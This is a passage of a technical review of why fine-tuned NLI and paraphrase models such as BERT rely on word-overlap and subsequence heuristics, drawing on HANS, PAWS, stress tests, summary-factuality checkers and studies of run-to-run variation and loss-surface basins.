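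Many of the counterexamples are also weak evidence against the heuristics. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation word that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify them correctly using the negation shortcut and still accept overlap everywhere else. Only 128 counterexamples lack this negation cue, compared with 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic.

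The supporting evidence, by contrast, includes pairs with only partial overlap, which Ravuru and Srivastava also linked to entailment. The association also appears outside MNLI. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that predicts entailment for pairs with the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle group and neutral for the lowest. The rule's weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57.0% before filtering and 54.1% afterwards. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33%. On a harder subset of the data, the rule scored 39.7%, so careful selection of examples can remove much of the association.

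### How quickly the bias appears

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested whether BERT already has the bias before fine-tuning. They turned each NLI pair into a fill-in-the-blank problem, with a hidden word between the premise and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". This resembles BERT's pretraining task, so it required no NLI training. BERT got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, which is close to no preference for either label.

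A small amount of fine-tuning changed this. With 32 examples, BERT got 98.3% of the entailed pairs right and 3.3% of the non-entailed ones. With 512, it got 100% and 0.1% right. Its MNLI accuracy was then 61.4%, so it was still distinguishing between ordinary pairs while labeling almost every HANS pair as entailed.

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Their results support this as a description of BERT's answers, but are less informative about why BERT acquires the bias so easily. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored only 42.0% on MNLI, so it could barely do the task in which the bias would appear. The training samples were also very small. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 0.6% of MNLI pairs have complete overlap, so a random sample of a few dozen would contain fewer than one on average. BERT must have generalised from something else, most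 likely the association between partial overlap and entailment.

A second experiment suggests that the association between overlap and entailment in the training data is not the only cause. Rajaee and colleagues divided the training pairs into four levels of overlap (complete, at least half, less than half and none) and sampled equally from each level for each label, which removed most of the association. With 512 examples, BERT still got 86.8% of the entailed HANS pairs right and only 15.8% of the non-entailed ones. The gap was smallest with 64 examples, at 69.8% against 35.1%. With 16 examples, the balanced sample produced a larger gap than the ordinary one. The results varied widely between runs, and overlap could still predict the label within the two middle levels. Even so, balancing should have helped more if the association were the whole cause. One explanation, which goes further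 than Rajaee and colleagues do, is that BERT's pretrained representations make overlap easy to detect, and fine-tuning only has to connect it to a label.

They also found a bias in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. These are some of the groups:

| Share of words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
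|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

When few words match, both models tend to label entailed hypotheses as non-entailed. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but the two sentences share no words. Such pairs are legitimately harder, since recognizing the entailment requires knowing that a couple consists of people and that grass is usually outdoors. But difficulty alone would not explain why BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises as its accuracy on entailed pairs falls. BERT seems to become less likely to predict entailment as overlap decreases.

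Complete overlap is still a special case. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs drops from 83.0% to 13.3% once every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If one word is new, as when "men" in the premise becomes "women" in the hypothesis, the model may be able to reject the pair from that word alone. It has no such clue with "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug", and must notice which adjective goes with which noun. Crowdworkers wrote these sentences, so the failure at complete overlap is not just a product of the templates in HANS. However, some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, because Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's labels are noisy, especially in rare groups like this one.

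### Ease of extraction against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, ask why fine-tuned BERT relies on word overlap when it has better information available. Earlier researchers had recovered semantic roles, such as who is following and who is being followed, from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. A model could use these roles to tell that "the lawyer followed the judge" does not entail "the judge followed the lawyer". Lovering and colleagues propose that a model's choice between two features depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides against the wrong one.

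They call the feature that determines the label the target feature, $t$, and the feature that merely accompanies it the spurious feature, $s$. Their measure of evidence is the share of all training examples that have $s$ without $t$. To measure extractability, they use minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots$, and both sides train a classifier on the blocks sent so far to predict the next one:

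$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_j\sum_{i\in B_j}-\log_2 p_j(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of sentence $x_i$ and $p_j$ is the classifier trained on the blocks before $B_j$. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts it well and the remaining labels cost few bits. The relative extractability of the target feature is $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, so a value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

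Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small LSTM and sequences of ten symbols. The spurious feature was the presence of the symbol 2. When the target was the presence of the symbol 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the 2 even though only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was a match between the first and last symbols, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

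They then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of their 20 datasets, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, they found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model followed the target feature almost perfectly. This rate tended to be lower when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained transformer. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, T5 followed the target even without counterexamples.

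The same account fits the overlap heuristics if overlap is easier to extract than the structure that decides entailment. Lovering and colleagues did not measure this, because none of their datasets involved NLI. Their results are also correlational, as they point out, so they do not prove that changing a feature's extractability would change how much a model uses it. The lowest nonzero rate of counterexamples they tried was 0.1%. In MNLI the rate is about 0.07% for lexical overlap and 0.004% for the subsequences that HANS tests, so the right structure would need to be nearly as easy to extract as overlap, or easier, for a model to learn it from so few counterexamples.

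*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes between encoding a linguistic feature and preferring to use it. Its experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa on examples that fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, to see which one the model would adopt. Pretraining taught RoBERTa to prefer linguistic rules, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models that learn from rewards also prefer more extractable features, so this preference is not limited to training on labelled examples.

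### Simplicity as a price

Recent theory gives a more general explanation, in which a learner trades off a rule's simplicity against its fit to the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on every training input. For example, the intended rule may be that two points lie on the same cycle of a graph, exactly half the cycle's length apart. If every connected pair in the training data meets that condition, the shorter rule "the two points are connected" gives the same answer on every training input. The heuristics do not quite meet this definition on MNLI, because a few MNLI pairs contradict them.

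Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, cover the case in which the shortcut is good but imperfect. They model learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the errors it leaves. With $N$ training examples, an ideal learner chooses the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with using the true probabilities. It gives up a shortcut for a more accurate rule only when the saving on labels exceeds the extra cost of describing the new rule.

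In the earlier calculation, that saving was 56 nats across the 284 subsequence pairs, or about 80 bits, roughly the information in ten characters of plain text. On these pairs alone, an ideal learner would adopt a grammatical rule only if describing the rule took fewer than 80 bits beyond what the learner already knew. That would be impossible for a learner without any grammar, but a pretrained model might need only a short addition. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining reduces the penalty on complex rules, so a model can adopt them with less data. If their account applies to BERT, its 4% score on HANS subsequences suggests that pretraining had not reduced the penalty enough.

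Their experiments support the theory in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks from scratch to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with colour as an easy but unreliable cue and shape as the correct one. The networks relied on colour when data was scarce and switched to shape as it increased. Across their experiments, including some with other features, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Fine-tuned language models may not follow the same curve, although *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which BERT-like models learned simple functions first during training.

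### Data or architecture?

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data. BERT got 0% on subject-object swaps such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet Goldberg found in 2019 that the same pretrained model was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing a verb's subject from its object. MNLI is far smaller than BERT's pretraining corpus, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased this ability. More plausibly, training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use the ability for inference. BERT's perfect score after training on HANS-like examples supports this explanation, since the architecture stayed the same and only the data changed.

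Architecture still limits what a model can learn from data. The Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, continued to fail on constructions that depend on order even after McCoy and colleagues gave it the same extra examples. SPINN did better than ESIM on subsequences and constituents after training on the same MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues think this is because the data contained some evidence against the heuristics that only a model with built-in phrase structure could use. SPINN's advantage was small and uneven, so this is weaker evidence than BERT's failure on swaps. BERT's advantage over the older models is also hard to interpret, because it differed from them in both architecture and pretraining.

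Work on images shows more directly that a network's design can influence which shortcut it learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which could predict the label. Networks with a standard activation function, the operation that transforms each unit's output, were prone to shortcut learning. Changing this function made the networks rely more on one part of the picture or the other, but did not completely prevent shortcuts.

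Fine-tuning may teach a similar heuristic even when models don't receive sentences as words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned models on graphs that represent each sentence's meaning by recording who did what to whom. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" still share many symbols. The paper suggests that a model could learn to associate these shared symbols with entailment, as text models do with shared words.

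The variety of the training data may matter as well as its quantity. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that Kawata and colleagues found that transformers trained on data with little diversity learned a shortcut based on position, while those trained on more diverse data learned to retrieve information by content, which worked on new inputs. If the same holds for NLI, 14 counterexamples would be too few partly because they cannot cover many constructions.

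Rajaee and colleagues found some evidence that examples other than direct counterexamples can also weaken the heuristic. They took BERT models already fine-tuned on MNLI and trained them further on about 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had either never learned or learned and then forgotten. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 29.3% to 55.9%. They then repeated the extra training without the 782 non-entailed pairs that had complete overlap by their measure, which differs from McCoy and colleagues'. Accuracy still rose to 50.3%, so most of the improvement came from pairs that do not directly contradict the heuristic. However, the models had already seen the 782 pairs during the first round of fine-tuning and might have improved less otherwise.

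## Does the failure appear on other tasks and test sets?

The failure also appears outside HANS. Models fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions accept nearly any two questions that contain the same words as duplicates, and models that check summaries tend to approve text copied from the source. Most of this evidence concerns word overlap in general. Of these tests, only HANS isolates unbroken runs of words, so the evidence for the subsequence heuristic still comes mostly from HANS.

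### Questions with their words swapped

QQP has about as few counterexamples as MNLI. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found that in about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 question pairs, both questions use the same words, and that only 20% of those pairs are not paraphrases. That is roughly 200 counterexamples, compared with 261 for lexical overlap in MNLI. Zhang et al. built the PAWS dataset to supply many more.

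The first method swaps words, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A program tags each word with its part of speech and treats the sequence of tags as a template. It then fills the slots from left to right, using every original word exactly once. In this example, "person" is the only noun and has to stay in place, so the only new sentence comes from swapping the adjectives "bad" and "good." A language model scores the results, and the program keeps a new sentence if its log-likelihood is no more than 3.0 below that of the original, which filters out most nonsense.

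People then corrected or rejected the generated sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair for their experiments only if at least four raters agreed. They excluded a pair in which one question asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the other asked the reverse, because the raters split three to two.

In the worked example, the first question is about whether people can reform and the second is about whether they can be corrupted. Answering one does not answer the other, so the correct label is "not a paraphrase". The lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong label, and so did BERT after fine-tuning on QQP. The subsequence heuristic makes no prediction, because the longest runs of words the two questions share are "Can a" and "person become". It makes no prediction for any swapped pair, because two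 sentences with exactly the same words have the same length, so one can be an unbroken run of the other only if they are identical.

Swapping usually changes the meaning. Raters judged that 67% of the swapped pairs from QQP and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. To balance the Wikipedia part, Zhang and colleagues also used back-translation, translating sentences into German and then back into English. This often reorders a sentence without changing its meaning, as when "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" becomes "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". They kept results that used nearly the same words as the original, and raters judged 95% of these to be paraphrases. They also created more non-paraphrases by pairing back-translations with swapped versions of the same sentence.

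"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" reports tests of six models on the part of PAWS made from QQP questions, which contains only pairs made by swapping words. Only BERT and DIIN did well after extra training. DIIN is a convolutional network that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after adding PAWS training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
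| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. BERT's 33.5% is barely better. A stricter threshold for "paraphrase" would not have fixed this. Zhang and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks true paraphrases above other pairs. BERT got 35.1%, and random ranking would get about 31%.

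Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and its ranking score to 83.1%, while its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. The weaker models' gains look larger than they are, because a model that labeled every pair as not a paraphrase would be about 69% accurate, and four of the six models scored below that even after the extra training. The Decomposable Attention model learned something from the new pairs, since its ranking score rose from 26.3% to 51.1%, but the bag-of-words model learned almost nothing.

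Splitting PAWS results by label shows the same one-sided errors as HANS. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on QQP for one pass through the data. The model classified 93.7% of the paraphrases in PAWS correctly, but only 9.3% of the non-paraphrases. The paper also introduces a high-overlap test for reading comprehension.

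PAWS also remained difficult for pretrained models that scored high on the lexical overlap part of HANS. RoBERTa-large classified 92.4% of the heuristic-inconsistent HANS pairs correctly after six epochs of fine-tuning on MNLI, but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS after six epochs on QQP. QQP and MNLI contain similar numbers of counterexamples, so a shortage of them cannot fully explain the difference.

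### Lowering the overlap

HANS and PAWS keep word overlap high while changing the correct label. Another test is to keep the label and lower the overlap. A model that treats shared words as evidence of entailment should then start to reject valid hypotheses that contain words missing from the premise.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) reduces the overlap between premise and hypothesis by adding "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The added phrase is always true, so it cannot change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" still entails "Tourists helped the lawyer and true is true", but only four of the hypothesis's eight words now come from the premise. The hypothesis is also no longer an unbroken run of words from the premise, so the test reduces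 lexical overlap and subsequence matches together and cannot separate their effects.

The six models tested, five LSTMs and one bag-of-words model, lost 10 to 27 percentage points of accuracy on the matched genres. Wrong "neutral" answers made up 33 to 39% of their errors on the original pairs and 74 to 86% on the altered ones, except for one model, where the share rose only to 43%. This pattern would be expected if the models relied on overlap, and it resembles the bias against low-overlap pairs that Rajaee and colleagues later found in BERT.

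The odd wording may account for some of the drop, though. People still agreed with the original label 91% of the time, but the models' training data did not contain such sentences. In a companion test, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" five times to the premise instead. This cannot reduce the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, yet accuracy again fell for all six models, and three did worse than on the altered hypotheses. Naik and colleagues count this change as lowering similarity too, since the two sentences have less in common overall, but it does not test the lexical overlap heuristic as defined for HANS.

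A retraining experiment also suggests that the failure depends on the wording. Naik and colleagues trained an LSTM on examples ending in "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on test pairs with that ending, but 49.0% on pairs ending in "green is not red". The model had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant additions in general.

McCoy and colleagues contrast the stress test with their own dataset, HANS. HANS shows that overlap can be enough for a model to answer "entailment", while the stress test suggests that a lack of overlap can prevent that answer even when it is correct.

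### Sentences that people wrote

The failure also appears on natural examples, but it is less severe than on HANS unless the overlap is complete. On crowd-written SNLI pairs, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples collapsed only when the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Rajaee and colleagues conclude from this that HANS covers a narrower problem than researchers had assumed.

Their complete-overlap group provides little evidence about subsequences because their measure ignores word order. One of their examples is "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" and "A little kid in blue sledding". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis skips "is", so it is not a subsequence in the NLI sense, which requires consecutive words. The group also includes reordered sentences and true subsequences, and BERT's 13.3% on its non-entailed pairs is an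 average over all of these types.

Older models also made errors when the two sentences differed by only one word. Naik and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and replaced a word with its opposite, producing pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The best of their six models correctly labelled 36.4% of these pairs as contradictions on the matched genres, and the worst 6.3%. On average, 86.4% of the errors were "entailment" answers. Overlap is a plausible cause, but the models may also not have learned which words are opposites. Naik and colleagues compared the best model with a weaker one that scored 11.6%. Among the opposites that both models got right, 89.8% had appeared in contradictory training pairs, compared with 57.2% of those that both got wrong. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always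 create a contradiction. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86 of 100 sampled pairs.

Naik and colleagues also read 100 of the errors that a leading LSTM model made on ordinary MNLI pairs, and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. These included pairs with high overlap that the model wrongly labelled "entailment" and pairs with low overlap that it wrongly labelled "neutral". The figure rests on their judgement of likely causes, but it suggests that word overlap contributed to a fair share of errors on ordinary data.

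### Checking summaries against their sources

A summary is factually consistent if its source document entails it, so developers have used NLI models to look for errors in machine-written summaries. A model that relied on the lexical overlap heuristic would label any summary built from the document's own words as consistent, and one that relied on the subsequence heuristic would do the same for copied passages.

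Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured two kinds of match between a summary and its source article. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also occur in the article, and density is the average length of the segments copied from the article. They compared these measures with two trained checkers, FactCC and DAE, on news summaries that people had rated for faithfulness.

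| Checker | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Some correlation with density is legitimate, because copied text is usually faithful. But density's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.4, roughly the same as DAE's. A checker that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore also have a correlation of about 0.4 with density, well below either value in the last column.

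This affected how summarisation systems were ranked. When Durmus and colleagues compared 16 systems in pairs, DAE picked the one that people considered more faithful 80.4% of the time, and density alone did so 81.0% of the time. Coverage did so only 56.5% of the time, so the length of copied runs was far more informative here than the number of shared words. They then compared only systems that were faithful but copied little. Density fell to 40.5%, FactCC to 38.3% and DAE to 37.9%, all worse than chance. A new checker, trained so that density could not be predicted from its internal representations, scored 59.2% on these systems, compared with 27.7% for a version of FactCC built on the same pretrained model.

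*Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) divided the summaries in FactCC's human-labelled test set into five groups, using a score that combined the share of a summary's words found in the document with how far the summary was one continuous copied fragment. On the group with a median score of 0.9, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and FactCC's synthetic data did little better than the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Most of its errors were inconsistent summaries that it called consistent. Of the results on summaries, this is the closest to the subsequence failures in HANS, although the score mixes copied runs with shared words and the premise is a whole article. FactCC's synthetic data may also have contributed to the bias, since a model trained on MNLI and *Falsesum*'s generated summaries did better on every group.

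Later checkers have related weaknesses. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small network to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. All six checkers they tested, including one that prompted GPT-4o-mini, did worse on summaries that this network judged confidently but wrongly. The network used several features, so the result can't be attributed to overlap alone.

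Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. They appended a random sentence from the source to summaries that contained an error. The error remained, but four of the six checkers raised their scores disproportionately, often by as much as when a person had corrected it. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two exceptions. Copying could explain the increase, although the added sentence is true and a checker might reasonably give some credit for it. Adding phrases with no content also inflated many scores, and overlap with the source would not explain that.

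### Does a good score on one test carry over to another?

If HANS, PAWS and other OOD sets measured the same skill, a model that improved on one should improve on the rest. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, updating only a small set of added weights. During training they repeatedly measured accuracy on seven OOD sets, including HANS, PAWS and whichever of MNLI and SNLI the model had not trained on.

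Scores on two OOD sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at NLI. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted the accuracy on each set $d$ from the in-distribution accuracy at the same point in training, $t$, and kept the difference:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{in}}).$$

Here $s_t^d$ is the accuracy on set $d$, $s_t^{\text{in}}$ is the in-distribution accuracy, and $f^d$ is a curve fitted to the data. A positive $e_t^d$ means the model did better on $d$ than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. The correlation between the $e_t^d$ values for two sets shows whether unexpectedly good results on one tend to come with unexpectedly good results on the other.

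Correlations between performance on different test sets followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models. Success on HANS is therefore not a dependable sign of success elsewhere. The raw scores also varied. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS. The largest OLMo2 model did slightly worse on MNLI (84.1%) but much better on HANS (66.7%) and PAWS (69.6%).

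These results do not rule out a common cause for the failures on HANS and PAWS. Many of the smaller models scored within a few points of 50% on both sets throughout, so there was little real variation to correlate. Each setting had only three training runs, and fine-tuning on 128 examples may differ from fine-tuning on all of MNLI. The HANS score was an average over all three heuristics and both labels, so an opposite change in the rest of the set could offset a change in subsequence bias.

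## Why do identically trained models generalise differently?

Fine-tuning involves random choices, and MNLI contains too few counterexamples to cancel out their effects. Two BERT models that differ only in those choices can score almost the same on MNLI, even if one rejects two-thirds of subject-object swaps and the other rejects none. Models vary less on subsequences. In a study of 100 fine-tuned models, every one got at least 86% of the heuristic-inconsistent subsequence pairs wrong.

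### One hundred runs of one recipe

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen started every run from the same pretrained BERT weights and trained for three passes through MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, a small layer on top of BERT that outputs the label.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs. There were 6,526 pairs that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong. These figures give no sign that the models had learned different rules.

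On HANS, the models were also consistent when the heuristics gave the right answer, with accuracies of 93% or more for each heuristic. The table shows their accuracy when the heuristics gave the wrong answer.

| Heuristic-inconsistent pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap, all** | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
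| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| **Subsequence, all** | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| NP/S | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Relative clause on subject | 0% | 7% | 23% |
| MV/RR | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| NP/Z | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| **Constituent, all** | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The subject-object swaps are the most surprising case, because a model only has to distinguish the subject from the object to get them right. Some runs produced a model that usually got them right, while others produced one that never did.

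Compared with these results, the single BERT model tested on HANS in 2019 was an unlucky run. It scored about one standard deviation below the mean both on swaps and on lexical overlap as a whole, but its 4% on subsequences was typical.

Earlier studies had found similar variation on artificial tasks. In one that McCoy, Min and Linzen cite, 50 networks trained to replace symbols all scored above 99% on in-distribution tests, but on one out-of-distribution test they ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The researchers had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data for those tasks. MNLI is a large collection of ordinary sentences that nobody designed to be ambiguous in this way, yet models trained on it varied almost as much in how they generalised.

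### Subsequence failures barely varied

The models in the 100-run study failed consistently on subsequences, although its title emphasises variability. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 2 points, and no run rejected more than 5% of the NP/S pairs or 2% of the MV/RR pairs. The main exception was pairs with a prepositional phrase attached to the subject, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted". Accuracy on these pairs reached 35% in the best run but averaged only 12%.

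The lexical overlap pairs in HANS include a related construction, in which the premise might be "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and the hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager". The premise again has a prepositional phrase after its subject, but the hypothesis reorders the premise's words instead of copying a continuous sequence. The models rejected 41% of these pairs on average, over three times the rate when the hypothesis was copied intact. The comparison is rough because the two constructions differ in other ways, but it suggests that many of the models learned to treat reordering as evidence against entailment without learning which neighbouring words belong together.

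A plausible reason is that MNLI has only 14 counterexamples to the subsequence heuristic of the kind HANS uses, far fewer than for lexical overlap. With so few, hardly any combination of starting weights and example order would lead a model away from the heuristic.

### How to tell whether two models found the same solution

McCoy, Min and Linzen conjecture that the variation comes from the shape of the loss surface. Each possible setting of a network's weights corresponds to a point on this surface, and the height of the point is the loss. Training moves the network downhill until it settles at a low point, called a local minimum. If many minima fit MNLI equally well but correspond to different rules, small differences at the start of training could decide which one a model reaches.

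Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this surface using the same 100 models. Their method relies on linear mode connectivity, which means that the straight line between two trained models never crosses a region of higher loss. To check a pair, they mixed the weights of models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ in different proportions:

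$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the mixture is the first model, at $\alpha=0$ it is the second, and at $\alpha=0.5$ every weight is the average of the two. Each mixture is a working network, so its loss can be measured without further training. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at steps of 0.1 in $\alpha$, using 512 pairs from MNLI's validation data.

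If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises in the middle, there is a barrier between the models. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big].$$

Here $\sup$ means the largest value over all mixtures. Barrier height can miss a hump that lies between two dips. Suppose that the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. It never exceeds the endpoints, so the barrier height is zero, but anyone moving from the first dip to the second would have to climb by 0.3. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any part of the line:

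$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta}\,\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\gamma,\theta_\beta),\qquad 0\le\gamma,\beta\le 1.$$

In the example, the convexity gap is 0.3. A group of models with small gaps between them occupies what Juneja and colleagues call a basin, a region of the surface where mixing models does not raise the loss much.

### Two regions, two kinds of heuristic

Juneja and colleagues calculated the gap for every pair of models and used a clustering algorithm to divide the models into two groups. The clustering did not use HANS results, but the groups performed differently on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the larger group. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller group rely on unordered sets of words, while those in the larger group are sensitive to constituent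 structure.

Neither region contains models that have solved the task. Models in the larger region did worse on pairs where the constituent heuristic gives the wrong answer, apparently because they recognised whole phrases and clauses and assumed the premise entailed them. "Bag of words" only approximately describes the smaller region, since a model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would also predict entailment for every constituent pair. Juneja and colleagues suspect that models which avoid the constituent heuristic have failed to learn syntax rather than found a better rule.

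The division into regions also leaves much of the variation unexplained. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with 88 models in one region and 12 in the other, splits the variance in lexical overlap accuracy into a part between regions and a part within them. In squared percentage points, the part between regions is

$$0.88\times0.12\times(30.1-9.6)^2\approx 44,$$

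out of a total of about 152, or 29%. Most of the rest comes from differences within the larger region, where the standard deviation was 11 points. A model's exact position is more informative than its group. The correlation between lexical overlap accuracy and a measure of how much closer a model was to one region's centre than the other's had a magnitude above 0.65.

Region membership predicted subsequence bias poorly. Models that did badly on subsequences tended to be in the smaller region, but the pattern was weaker than for the other two heuristics. Juneja and colleagues therefore reject the idea that models in different regions differ in their sensitivity to word position. If they did, region membership should predict how a model treats unbroken runs of words, because recognising a run requires information about word position. They conclude that the models differ in their sensitivity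 to syntax.

That argument would be stronger if subsequence accuracy had varied more. Every model scored between 1% and 14%, which left little variation for region membership to predict. In practice, though, models that reached the better region still relied on the subsequence heuristic.

### Do runs get stuck?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether more training would move models out of the region with worse PAWS scores. They repeated the clustering at three stages of training for 100 BERT models fine-tuned on QQP, which also formed two groups. Some models near the boundary drifted to the better region. Those deep inside either region moved closer to its centre, so their final group could be predicted early.

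These runs lasted only three passes through the data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, which used the same setup for MNLI, notes that fine-tuning beyond ten passes significantly improved HANS accuracy. With longer training, models may leave the weaker region or improve within it.

The QQP regions are also weaker evidence of different strategies. Their average F1 scores on PAWS were 43.6% and 42.4%, a much smaller gap than on HANS. The regions corresponded more closely to in-distribution performance on QQP than to performance on PAWS, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics PAWS tests may not separate them.

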